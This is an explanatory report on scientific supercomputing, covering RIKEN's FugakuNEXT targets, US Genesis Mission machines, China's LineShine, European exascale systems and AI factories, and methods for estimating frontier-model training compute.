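Suppose an engineer wants to compare 10,000 designs, and a full simulation of each takes one unit of energy, or 10,000 units in total. If 500 simulations are enough to train a surrogate, and the engineer then fully simulates the 100 designs with the best predicted results, the total falls to about 600 units, roughly a seventeenth as much (ignoring the small amount of energy the network uses). If training took 5,000 simulations, the total would be 5,100 units, just over half the original. Surrogates therefore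 save the most energy when many people reuse them or when the training data already exist.

According to Dongarra and colleagues, AI models trained on 40 years of past weather produce a ten-day forecast in seconds rather than hours, and on standard measures they are competitive with the European forecasting centre's physics-based model. But AI models fail outside the range of their training data. Dongarra and colleagues note that these models cannot predict tornadoes, although fine-grained fluid simulations now can, and that generative models don't easily incorporate known physical laws.

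When a surrogate replaces only part of a program, the rest limits the speedup. If the replaced part took 90% of the running time, the program can become at most ten times faster, even if the surrogate takes no time. A 25-fold speedup would require replacing 96%. Lockwood reports that in a 2025 talk, Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's computing centre, expected surrogates to give 10- to 25-fold speedups. He combined these with 10- to 20-fold from hardware and two- to eightfold from lower precision, for a combined speedup of 200 to 1,000 times or more. Those factors multiply only in a program that benefits fully from all of them. RIKEN's formal goal is a more modest speedup of "tens of times" for applications that combine simulation with AI.

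### Running simulation and AI together

A surrogate model that replaces part of a simulation has to produce results while the simulation runs, perhaps at every time step. Simulation codes are mostly written in Fortran or C++ and AI software mostly in Python, so passing data between them can take as much time as the surrogate saves.

RIKEN is considering two ways to combine simulations with neural networks. In the first, the simulation and the neural network share a node, so the data hardly move. Both have to fit into the GPUs' memory, and the GPUs need to perform well at both FP64 and low-precision arithmetic. In the second, they run on separate parts of the machine and communicate over the interconnect. The interconnect needs low latency if the simulation waits for each answer from the neural network, but total bandwidth matters more if the simulation is producing training data.

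FugakuNEXT's CPUs and GPUs will probably have a direct link, Nvidia's NVLink-C2C, that lets each read the other's memory without the program first copying the data. Some developers told RIKEN they rely on shared memory, but most prefer to control data transfers themselves and care more about the link's speed.

RIKEN also wants AI agents to propose hypotheses, write simulation code and launch the runs. It expects that thousands of agents might execute code in parallel, and then CPU speed would matter most. RIKEN acknowledges that it is still unclear how agents will fit into scientific work, and this is the least developed of its aims.

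### Designing hardware with the applications

In co-design, engineers and application developers choose hardware features together, based on how much each feature would speed up real programs. For FugakuNEXT, RIKEN surveyed developers and analysed about 3.13 million jobs that ran for at least an hour on Fugaku. Only 734 used more than 30% of the machine's peak arithmetic speed, and only 93 used more than half.

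RIKEN's own examples only partly support its conclusion that memory bandwidth limits most of the work. A particle physics code used 67% of the available memory bandwidth and a fluid dynamics code used 43%. GENESIS used about 4% of peak arithmetic speed and 5% of memory bandwidth, and the weather code SCALE used 4% and 9%. Something else must be slowing those two down, such as communication between nodes or delays in fetching scattered data, so more memory bandwidth alone may not speed them up much.

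The choice of CPU–GPU link also shows how hard co-design is in practice. RIKEN's application team recommended the fast option, but neither RIKEN nor Nvidia could simulate how applications would perform at different link speeds, so the team relied on developers' preferences and on examples from Nvidia, which makes the link.

Dongarra and colleagues think co-design is still the exception in scientific computing. They attribute this to short, fragmented funding and to chip makers earning most of their money from AI and cloud customers. Most production codes still have to adapt to hardware that already exists.

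### The proposal to cut energy a hundredfold

Dongarra, Reed and Gannon are computer scientists who have long worked on supercomputing. They argue that science can no longer steer the computer industry by buying the first and largest machines, so it should use what the AI market produces and also invest in alternatives. They sum up their view in seven maxims:

1. Supercomputing now means numerical simulation and generative AI working together.
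2. Energy and data movement are the scarce resources, rather than arithmetic.
3. Benchmarks reflect the machines that vendors are already building and rarely change the market.
4. The best systems come from co-design that starts with the whole scientific workflow and chooses the parts afterwards.
5. Research needs large prototypes that may fail; otherwise it is just procurement.
6. Carefully prepared data and trained models are lasting assets.
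7. Computing for science needs new kinds of partnership between governments and companies.

Some researchers want benchmarks that test a complete task. A climate benchmark, for example, could combine a high-resolution simulation with AI models of small-scale processes, take in observations, and report energy use and forecast quality as well as time. This would be a better guide to scientific value than HPL, but it would be harder to run and compare because people would have to agree on what counts as a trustworthy forecast.

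Their main proposal is a national programme to match the validated scientific output of today's frontier AI data centres using about one-hundredth of the energy per result. It would combine energy-saving algorithms, hardware with more efficient memory and networks, and software that measures the energy used for each result. They want many small "science engines" at research institutions across the country instead of one giant machine. They argue that studies of climate, materials and fusion often consist of many separate jobs, which smaller machines can handle at lower cost.

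The paper doesn't say how much each part would contribute to the factor of 100, and it sets no date or total budget. The seventeenfold saving in the engineering example came from one favourable use of surrogates. Reaching 100 would take a further sixfold gain from hardware and algorithms, and the remaining simulations would be the hardest to replace. The paper suggests investments of tens of millions of dollars in prototypes. It presents the programme as a complement to the Genesis Mission, the US government's effort to build an AI platform for science, and warns that public science could otherwise end up permanently renting computers "designed for someone else's business model".

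### FugakuNEXT

FugakuNEXT is the most fully documented attempt to put these ideas into a single machine. RIKEN is developing it with Fujitsu, which supplies the CPUs, and Nvidia, which supplies the GPUs. They completed the basic design in February 2026, and the machine should start operating in Kobe around 2030. RIKEN has three performance goals:

- existing scientific applications should run at least 5 to 10 times faster than on Fugaku
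- AI work should reach at least 50 exaFLOP/s in practice
- applications that combine simulation and AI should run tens of times faster

The machine's compute nodes and their network can draw at most 40 megawatts, and storage and other equipment can draw up to 2 megawatts more. RIKEN will decide the number of nodes in 2027 and can cap the chips' power or switch some nodes off to stay under the limit. Cooling the machine at full power takes about 58,000 litres of water a minute. The design avoids chillers, so part of the machine may have to stand idle on hot summer days in Kobe.

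The target table in the Japanese edition of RIKEN's report gives these minimum figures:

| | CPUs | GPUs | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak (vector units) | 0.048 exaFLOP/s | 2.6 exaFLOP/s | 0.537 exaFLOP/s |
| FP16/BF16 peak (matrix units) | 1.5 exaFLOP/s | 150 exaFLOP/s | 2.15 exaFLOP/s |
| FP8 peak (matrix units) | 3 exaFLOP/s | 300 exaFLOP/s | – |
| FP8 peak with sparsity | – | 600 exaFLOP/s | – |
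| Memory | 10 pebibytes | 10 pebibytes | 4.85 pebibytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 petabytes/s | 800 petabytes/s | 163 petabytes/s |

The table gives the FP64 gain over Fugaku as 5.7 times, but the 2.6 exaFLOP/s it lists for the GPUs, plus the CPUs' share, is only 4.9 times Fugaku's peak. The higher ratio fits a GPU target of 3.0 exaFLOP/s, which Matsuoka (2025) gave in the presentation *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum*. Even at 3.0 exaFLOP/s, the machine planned for 2030 would be roughly as fast in FP64 as the leading machines of 2026, such as El Capitan, which peaks at 2.8.

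Memory bandwidth also rises about 4.9-fold, so applications limited by either FP64 speed or memory should run about five times faster without much redesign. That is the bottom of RIKEN's range of 5 to 10 times, and reaching the top would take better software. Assuming HPCG needs six bytes of memory traffic per FLOP, FugakuNEXT could score at most about 130 petaFLOP/s on it, six times LineShine's score.

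For AI, FugakuNEXT would be about 70 times as fast as Fugaku in FP16. RIKEN wants 50 exaFLOP/s in practice, a third of the FP16 peak, which looks achievable with well-tuned software. AIwire (2025) carried an announcement that FugakuNEXT should become the first "Zetta-scale" supercomputer, but even its FP8 peak with sparsity would be 0.6 zettaFLOP/s. Without sparsity it would be 0.3 zettaFLOP/s, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

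The design is far from final. RIKEN planned to choose the GPU memory technology by the end of 2026 and the GPUs' main features by mid-2027. It has until the end of 2027 to decide on the networks.

One network choice is how many GPUs to join with fast scale-up links. In Nvidia's NVL72 design, dedicated switches connect 72 GPUs, which would be 18 of FugakuNEXT's nodes. In NVL4, direct bridges connect only the four GPUs in one node. NVL4 needs no special switches or copper backplane, which leaves room in the rack for ordinary network switches. However, any job using more than four GPUs must send data over the slower scale-out network.

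Judging by Fugaku's job records, groups of 72 GPUs would be large enough for about half of all jobs, and groups of 576 for about 90%. RIKEN's application team therefore favours 72. Groups of 576 would also suit AI training. For the scale-out network, the team estimates that 600 gigabytes per second per GPU is enough, although the factors it lists multiply to about 1,200. Both figures are far above the 50 gigabytes per second that each of Lux's chips has.

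The other major choice is how to divide each GPU between vector and matrix hardware, since both use space and power on the same chip. Vector units apply one operation to a row of separate numbers, which suits most simulation codes. Matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is far more efficient for AI but of little use to a program that doesn't multiply matrices.

The FP64 target is the hardest to meet. RIKEN assumes 13,600 GPUs in its planning, so each would need about 190 trillion FP64 operations per second, nearly six times what Vera Rubin offers. The FP16 and memory targets require only about 2.7 to 2.8 times Vera Rubin's figures. The FP64 speed of Nvidia's GPUs has been flat for three generations, so either Nvidia would have to raise it for one customer or RIKEN would have to accept a lower speed.

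RIKEN's application team seems prepared for much lower FP64 and FP32 vector speed. It argues that overall performance might still improve, because most of the codes it tested are memory-bound. That is a reasonable bet for those codes but a poor one for programs like GENESIS. The team plans to measure how much precision such programs need by running them on hardware with little FP64 capacity.

### Is any of this meant to train a frontier model?

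Neither RIKEN nor Dongarra and colleagues list training a frontier language model as an aim. Emulating FP64 is useful only to science. Surrogates and coupled simulations use AI as a scientific tool, usually with small networks. RIKEN notes that these networks often run in FP32 or FP64, so they can't make full use of the low-precision hardware. Moving less data would help both science and AI, and Dongarra and colleagues argue that AI companies face the same limits on memory and energy.

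RIKEN's target of 50 exaFLOP/s is the only one for AI performance in general. The uses RIKEN lists include running models for researchers, adapting existing models and training small ones. On larger models, its report only raises a question for later work: whether users will need the entire machine to build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to particular tasks.

Other plans for the machine assume that the most capable general models will come from elsewhere. *FugakuNEXT* (Kondo, 2025), a presentation to a government committee, describes a RIKEN programme that further trains general-purpose models on research data to make scientific ones. For writing software, RIKEN wants to use outside state-of-the-art models for planning and its own adapted models for sensitive code.

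FugakuNEXT has an industrial aim. Matsuoka and Kondo (2026), in *Promoting the Development of FugakuNEXT through "Made with Japan"*, warn that Japan depends almost entirely on foreign foundation models and that no Japanese model is in use worldwide. They put the country's deficit in digital trade at about 6.7 trillion yen in 2024 and cite a forecast of more than 18 trillion by 2035. They propose building on Japan's strengths in supercomputers, CPUs and optical networks, and controlling technologies that other countries need. Selling Fujitsu's CPUs to data centres would serve that aim even if Japan had no rival to ChatGPT.

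Dongarra and colleagues want public investment in scientific foundation models, such as models for weather or materials, and would treat them as shared infrastructure. But the fleet of small, efficient machines they propose would be poorly suited to pre-training a frontier model.

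## The machines being built in the United States, China and Europe

Japan is designing FugakuNEXT around a GPU from Nvidia, which earns most of its money from AI companies. The United States and Europe are buying their next public machines in the same market, while China has built its own processor. These machines differ in how well their hardware suits simulation or AI, and in whether governments or private investors pay for them.

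| Machine | Location | Main chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Open since November 2026 |
| Doudna | Berkeley, California | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Due in mid-2027 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD MI430X | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Late |
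| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | No date |
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 45,360 LX2 CPUs | Running |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Running |
| Alice Recoque | Near Paris, France | AMD MI430X | Under contract |

### The Genesis Mission

Most of the American machines now serve the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The department has 17 national laboratories, whose supercomputers include El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. It wants researchers to be able to combine these machines with the laboratories' instruments, data and AI models.

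The Department of Energy's March 2026 slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, list the main parts of the plan. The American Science Cloud will give researchers a single way to log in, find data and run jobs at the laboratories or on commercial clouds. A consortium of laboratory teams is writing reusable software for building and testing scientific AI models. Small teams can win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years.

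Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said in November 2026 that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. He wants to double the productivity of America's roughly $1 trillion in annual research spending within a decade. There is no agreed way to measure that, and Gil avoided tying success to any single result.

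The US Department of Energy now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to ordinary research grants, and AMD sells Lux as an "SI + HPC" (high-performance computing) supercomputer. The new term doesn't mean that the machines or models have become superhuman.

In July 2026, a White House official announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). In October, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google (The Vanguard USA, *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*).

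The companies pledged computing credits and software, not cash, and the White House did not explain how the companies valued the credits or when they would deliver them. If the companies used list prices, the credits could cost them far less than $2.4 billion. Such credits give the laboratories time on existing commercial hardware, not new machines.

### Lux

Oak Ridge opened Lux to scientists on 16 November 2026. HPE, which also built El Capitan and Frontier, assembled it. AMD supplied the processors and networking hardware and paid part of the cost. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux as one of two machines covered by a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy, but doesn't give each side's share.

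AMD gets computing time in return. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, about half for the Genesis Mission and the rest for AMD, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). TechRadar reports that AMD's share is for sale. A node-hour is one node running for an hour, and each Lux node has eight GPUs, so the public half equals about 200 nodes, or 1,600 GPUs, running all year. Lux has about 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, of which Genesis researchers get the use of about 4,000.

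One of the first Genesis projects on Lux is building AI agents that help design fusion power plants, including how engineers would inspect and repair them. Another produces custom models for materials problems, such as the fine structure of 3D-printed alloys. A third forecasts river flow and water temperature weeks to years ahead for power plants in the Tennessee Valley. Researchers can submit jobs through Slurm, the queueing system that most supercomputing centres use, or Kubernetes, which cloud companies use to keep services running.

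The deal brought Lux to Oak Ridge quickly. The laboratory announced Lux and Discovery together in October 2025 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems*). Lux opened 13 months later, while Discovery, which the department is buying through a conventional competition, will arrive in 2028. The financing explains only part of the difference, because Lux uses a chip that AMD was already selling and Discovery needs one that was still in development.

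### Doudna, Discovery and the Los Alamos machines

The department is paying for its other new machines in the traditional way. Doudna, named after the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, will replace Perlmutter at NERSC, the computing centre of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Dell is building it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. NERSC serves about 11,000 researchers in the sciences the department funds, so Doudna will have to run a wide mix of simulations, data analysis and AI. The department's March schedule also includes Cech, a smaller early-access system on which users can prepare their programs.

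Discovery will succeed Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each node will have one AMD CPU and four MI430X GPUs. The laboratory promises "significantly greater performance than Frontier" in every part of the system, but its *Discovery, the game-changing successor to Frontier, is coming!* doesn't give the number of nodes or the speed of each one, so nobody outside the project can yet calculate the machine's peak speed.

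In June 2026, Oak Ridge chose the first nine research projects for Discovery in a peer-reviewed competition. Specialists from the laboratory and the manufacturers will work with each team so that its software is ready when the machine opens. Oak Ridge calls this co-design, but AMD and HPE have already settled the main hardware, so most of the work will be adapting programs to it.

Los Alamos National Laboratory is getting two machines, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028. HPE and Nvidia are building them for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) describes a platform for both conventional simulation and AI agents, and reports that the laboratory would receive a first test server in the summer of 2026.

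### Solstice

Argonne's Solstice is the largest and least certain machine in the American plans. Argonne, Nvidia, Oracle and the Department of Energy announced in October 2025 that it would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and that a smaller system, Equinox, would have 10,000. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promised "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" and said that researchers would train new frontier models for open science on both machines.

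The partners gave no price or opening date for Solstice. Lockwood noted that it was unclear who was paying for it or even where it would be located. He thought Equinox sounded like an early-access version of Solstice.

Nvidia and Argonne have since described the machines' progress differently. In NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, an account of a public discussion in May 2026, Nvidia's Ian Buck said that Equinox was "being stood up now" and that Solstice would use Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. In June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". A month later, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* put them in the "early stages of development".

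Buck gave Solstice's speed as 5,000 exaFLOP/s. That is 50 petaFLOP/s per chip, more than 12 times Vera Rubin's FP16 speed, so it must be an FP4 figure. The FP16 peak would be about 400 exaFLOP/s, compared with about 250 for the original Blackwell design.

On 21 July 2026, Argonne published a request for information, asking companies for ideas on a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation on its grounds. The request did not commit the laboratory to buying anything. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that the centre would have computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, supplied by Nvidia as "anchor partner". Argonne was still looking for one or more companies to assemble the system or provide the infrastructure.

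Argonne wants private investors to pay for most of the centre. It estimates that the first phase will need at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months, more than the federal commitments announced that week for the whole Genesis expansion. According to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), the laboratory also asked which organisations might use, sponsor or reserve capacity.

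The centre is probably Solstice with its financing reopened. This is an inference, because neither Smith nor Washington Technology mentions Solstice or Oracle, but the evidence is fairly strong. Both plans have the same laboratory, chip supplier, number of GPUs and programme. Argonne also says the centre would be the world's largest AI computing resource for science, engineering and medicine, which would be an odd claim if it expected a separate machine of equal size on the same campus. The main reason for doubt is that the laboratory was now looking for companies to do the kind of work that Oracle seemed to have taken on.

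Answers were due by 21 August. As of early December 2026, no investor, builder or opening date had been publicly announced. Equinox is also late. NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026, but when Lux opened in November, Oak Ridge called Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission.

The private investors would presumably need to earn back their money. Spread evenly over five years, the $6 billion for hardware and buildings comes to $1.2 billion a year, or about $1.40 per GPU-hour if 100,000 GPUs run around the clock, excluding electricity, staff and interest. If scientists used half of the hours for free, the other half would have to bring in about $2.70 per GPU-hour to cover the same costs. The project's finances depend on how many hours Argonne wants for science and how much commercial customers will pay for the rest.

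Universities worry about being priced out. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents 112 research computing organisations, replied to Argonne on 20 August. CASC (2026) asked for a low-cost tier for researchers and students, including those at smaller institutions, and for institutions to be allowed to reserve capacity together. It also asked Argonne to plan user accounts, training and data transfer along with the hardware, so that people can use the machine.

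### LineShine

China's LineShine is already running, and its design is quite different from that of any American machine. The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center company built it with partners, starting hardware development in 2023. According to Dongarra, it has 22,680 nodes in about 90 cabinets. Each node has two LX2 processors, each with 304 cores that use the Arm instruction set, which most phones also use.

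Every core has its own matrix and vector units, so a program can switch between ordinary code, vector operations and matrix operations without copying data to a separate chip such as a GPU. Compilers and libraries convert suitable calculations into matrix form, including ones like grid simulations that programmers don't normally write that way.

LineShine's main weakness for AI is memory. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of HBM and 256 gigabytes of slower memory, while each GPU in Lux has 288 gigabytes of HBM. A large AI model on LineShine would have to keep much of its data in the slower memory, and the software would have to move each piece into HBM shortly before the cores needed it. LineShine also has about 11 times as many processors as Lux has GPUs, so a training run would have to coordinate many more chips.

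Each of its nodes can send 200 gigabytes per second to the rest of the machine, or 100 gigabytes per second for each processor. Relative to FP16 speed, each processor has about 20 times the bandwidth of a GPU in Lux. This suits simulations in which the nodes exchange data at every time step.

American export controls are a possible reason for building LineShine with a Chinese-designed CPU, which avoids the need for American GPUs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, shortly before work on LineShine began. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, introduces home-grown processors with the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention.

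Dongarra instead explains LineShine as a way to combine simulation and AI on one processor, and doesn't discuss export controls. Both reasons could apply. He also reports that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process are unknown, so it is impossible to tell how far LineShine depends on foreign technology or whether China could produce many more machines like it.

LineShine is mostly used for science, and many of its projects combine simulation with AI. One global climate simulation divides the Earth into squares a kilometre wide and uses AI models for processes in the air and ocean that are too small to simulate directly, which reduces the computation needed by 62%. A drug-discovery project searched 10 trillion possible compounds in 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes. An AI model proposed molecules that chemists could make through known reactions, and detailed simulations periodically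 corrected the model.

Another team trains AI models with a billion parameters to predict the forces between atoms. Dongarra lists 14 projects on LineShine that competed for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, the best-known awards in supercomputing. Three became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize.

Dongarra does not give LineShine's price or access rules. The Shenzhen centre is a public institution, but it is unclear how much the cloud company contributed. LineShine may not be China's only machine of this size, because Chinese centres have submitted few large systems to the TOP500 in recent years.

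### JUPITER, Alice Recoque and the European AI factories

European countries pool their money through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body that buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. Its largest is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. EuroHPC pays half of JUPITER's budget of about €500 million, which includes several years of operation, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay the other half. Researchers across Europe can apply for time on the machine, as can companies.

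JUPITER's main module has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. That gives it roughly the computing power of 24,000 H100s, more than twice that of Lux, although its owners bought it as a general scientific supercomputer. The design also includes a smaller module with Rhea1, a European CPU from SiPearl, for programs that run poorly on GPUs.

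Alice Recoque will be Europe's second public exascale machine. EuroHPC signed the contract in November 2025 with a group led by the French manufacturer Bull, then part of Eviden. The machine will be at a French atomic energy commission site south of Paris and will use MI430X GPUs, the same model Oak Ridge chose for Discovery. EuroHPC, France and its partner countries share the cost of more than €500 million.

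EuroHPC has selected 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with AI hardware, training courses and staff who help companies and researchers use the hardware. Some will upgrade existing machines and others will get new ones. In September 2026, EuroHPC chose Bull to lead the €387 million contract for LUMI-AI in Finland, according to Kelly (2026) in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. By then, the French government had taken Bull back into public ownership.

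HammerHAI in Stuttgart is a much smaller AI factory. EuroHPC, the German government and the state of Baden-Württemberg are paying its €55 million cost. HPE is building it with Nvidia Blackwell chips and promises more than 15 exaFLOP/s of peak "AI inference performance". If that is an FP4 speed, the machine has about 1,900 H100-equivalents if the figure assumes sparsity, or 3,800 if it doesn't. Its intended users include engineering firms, car makers and start-ups that don't want to send their data to a commercial cloud.

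The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories are closer to Solstice. The Commission wants up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025. Companies would build and run the sites and provide most of the money, while the EU and the host countries would cover a minority of the computing costs in return for access. By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, but these don't oblige anybody to invest, so they are weak evidence of how many sites Europe will get. In January 2026, EU governments approved a legal change allowing EuroHPC to support the projects.

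### Simulation or AI, public or private

The ratio of a chip's FP16 speed to its FP64 speed is a rough test of what a machine is for. A high ratio means that the designers put AI first instead of dividing the chip's circuits fairly evenly between the two formats.

| Chip | Machines | FP16 peak ÷ FP64 peak |
|---|---|---|
| LX2 | LineShine | 4 |
| Nvidia GH200 | JUPITER | About 30 |
| AMD MI355X | Lux | About 32 |
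| Nvidia Blackwell | Equinox, HammerHAI | About 60 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Doudna, Solstice as of May 2026 | About 120 |

By this test, LineShine is clearly a simulation machine that can also do AI. The ratio is a weaker guide to what buyers of the other machines intend. Doudna will serve thousands of scientists who run simulations, yet its chips have the most lopsided ratio in the table, and each is no faster in FP64 than Nvidia's H200. Programs limited by memory speed will still benefit, because Vera Rubin's memory is much faster. Programs limited by FP64 speed will gain only if Doudna has more chips than its predecessor, or if programmers can switch parts of the work to lower precision. AMD designed the MI430X for both simulation and AI, with more FP64 hardware than its AI chips, which helps explain why Oak Ridge and France chose it.

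Private investors have funded the AI machines because they can rent out AI chips to thousands of companies. Few customers want to rent an FP64 supercomputer, so governments pay for Doudna, Discovery and Alice Recoque. Companies that need simulation usually buy their own machines. The Italian energy company Eni, for example, uses HPC6, eighth in the TOP500, to study underground oil and gas deposits.

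Europe's exascale machines cost around half a billion euros each, which governments can pay over several years. A centre with 100,000 of the newest GPUs costs at least ten times as much, and both Argonne and the Commission have turned to investors for most of the money. The public gives up some control but may still benefit overall. If investors in the Argonne centre accepted the terms AMD accepted for Lux, scientists would get half of the machine's time, more than 20 times the GPU-hours they now get on Lux.

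## How much computation it takes to train a frontier model

The largest publicly known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so nearly all the others are outside estimates, which vary with the method and what the analyst counts.

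### What belongs to a run and what doesn't

A small machine can do as much computation as a large one if it runs for longer. If H100s reach 30% of their 16-bit peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours. A developer could get that many from 25,000 chips in five months or from 100,000 chips in 39 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, either option would cost about $190 million.

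The usual figure covers only the final run, which produces the released model. It leaves out the smaller runs developers use to test their methods, failed runs, and models they never release.

The training total also leaves out the computation used to serve the model to users. Processing one token takes about two FLOP for each active parameter (one the model uses for that token). A model with 500 billion active parameters would therefore use about 10^12 FLOP per token, and would have to process about 100 trillion tokens to use as much computation as a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

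### Counting operations

Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of training compute, counts operations from the model's size and training data when it can, because estimates from chip time usually require a guess at utilisation (*Estimation*).

The rule of 6 × parameters × training tokens is a shortcut. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, Epoch AI instead added up the operations layer by layer. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token, and adding the backward pass triples that. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

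Applied to all 213 million of the model's parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 operations, 38% more than the detailed count. About 60 million of those parameters are in tables where the model looks up a list of numbers for each word, which takes no multiplication. Leaving them out brings the shortcut within 3% of the detailed count. These tables hold a tiny share of the parameters in today's large models, so the shortcut is more accurate for them.

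Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few of them, so the formula should use the number of active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, using the total would overestimate the training compute eightfold. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the figure.

### A model worked both ways

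Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model released in July 2024, to check one method against the other. It pre-trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens and reported 30.84 million H100-hours of training time. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
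| Chip time, 30% utilisation | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip time, 40% utilisation | the same, × 0.4 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip time, 50% utilisation | the same, × 0.5 | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. The chips therefore averaged about 35% of their peak over all the reported hours. An estimate based only on chip-hours would be 16% too high at an assumed 40% of peak, and 45% too high at 50%. Part of the gap between the methods may come from hours spent on work outside the operation count, such as fine-tuning or repeating steps after a breakdown.

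Most estimates rest on much less information. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of its "confident" estimates, 10 of its "likely" ones and 31 of its "speculative" ones. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore covers a range from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. An estimate for a language model can still be "confident" if the utilisation is a guess. For MedBERT, a small medical model, the developers reported using one chip for one week but did not report the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

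When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can still estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to training compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. This assumes that the developer used its compute about as efficiently as the others did. A developer with better training methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so the method would overestimate how much it used.

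### The growth of five times a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase is about 10,000-fold. The estimate is based on the top five models by training compute.

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute, plotted against release date. The line rises by 0.7 a year, which means compute grows about fivefold a year (10^0.7 ≈ 5). A threefold error in one model's estimate moves its point by only about half a unit, while the whole line climbs four units, so the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. Errors that all go in the same direction would distort the trend more. If the line's recent end were three times too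 high, the true growth rate would be about 4 times a year.

Other samples give similar rates. An earlier Epoch AI study found that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in each of four groups: all notable models, frontier models, top language models, and the top models of leading companies. For models since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth by a factor of 4.4 a year.

To see where the growth comes from, Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each part of the training-compute formula. It used a broader sample than the one behind the fivefold figure. It started with notable models of all kinds released since 2018, dropped those fine-tuned from an existing model, and kept those in the top ten by training compute at release.

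| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | About 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | About 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | About 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, their shares of growth are calculated using logarithms. Their combined growth rate is 3.6 times a year, while a direct fit to training compute in the same sample gives 4.2 times. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since some developers publish the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse. For models with all three figures, the rate is 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had usable data. In an analysis of only the top five models at each date, the share of growth from more chips rises to 48%.

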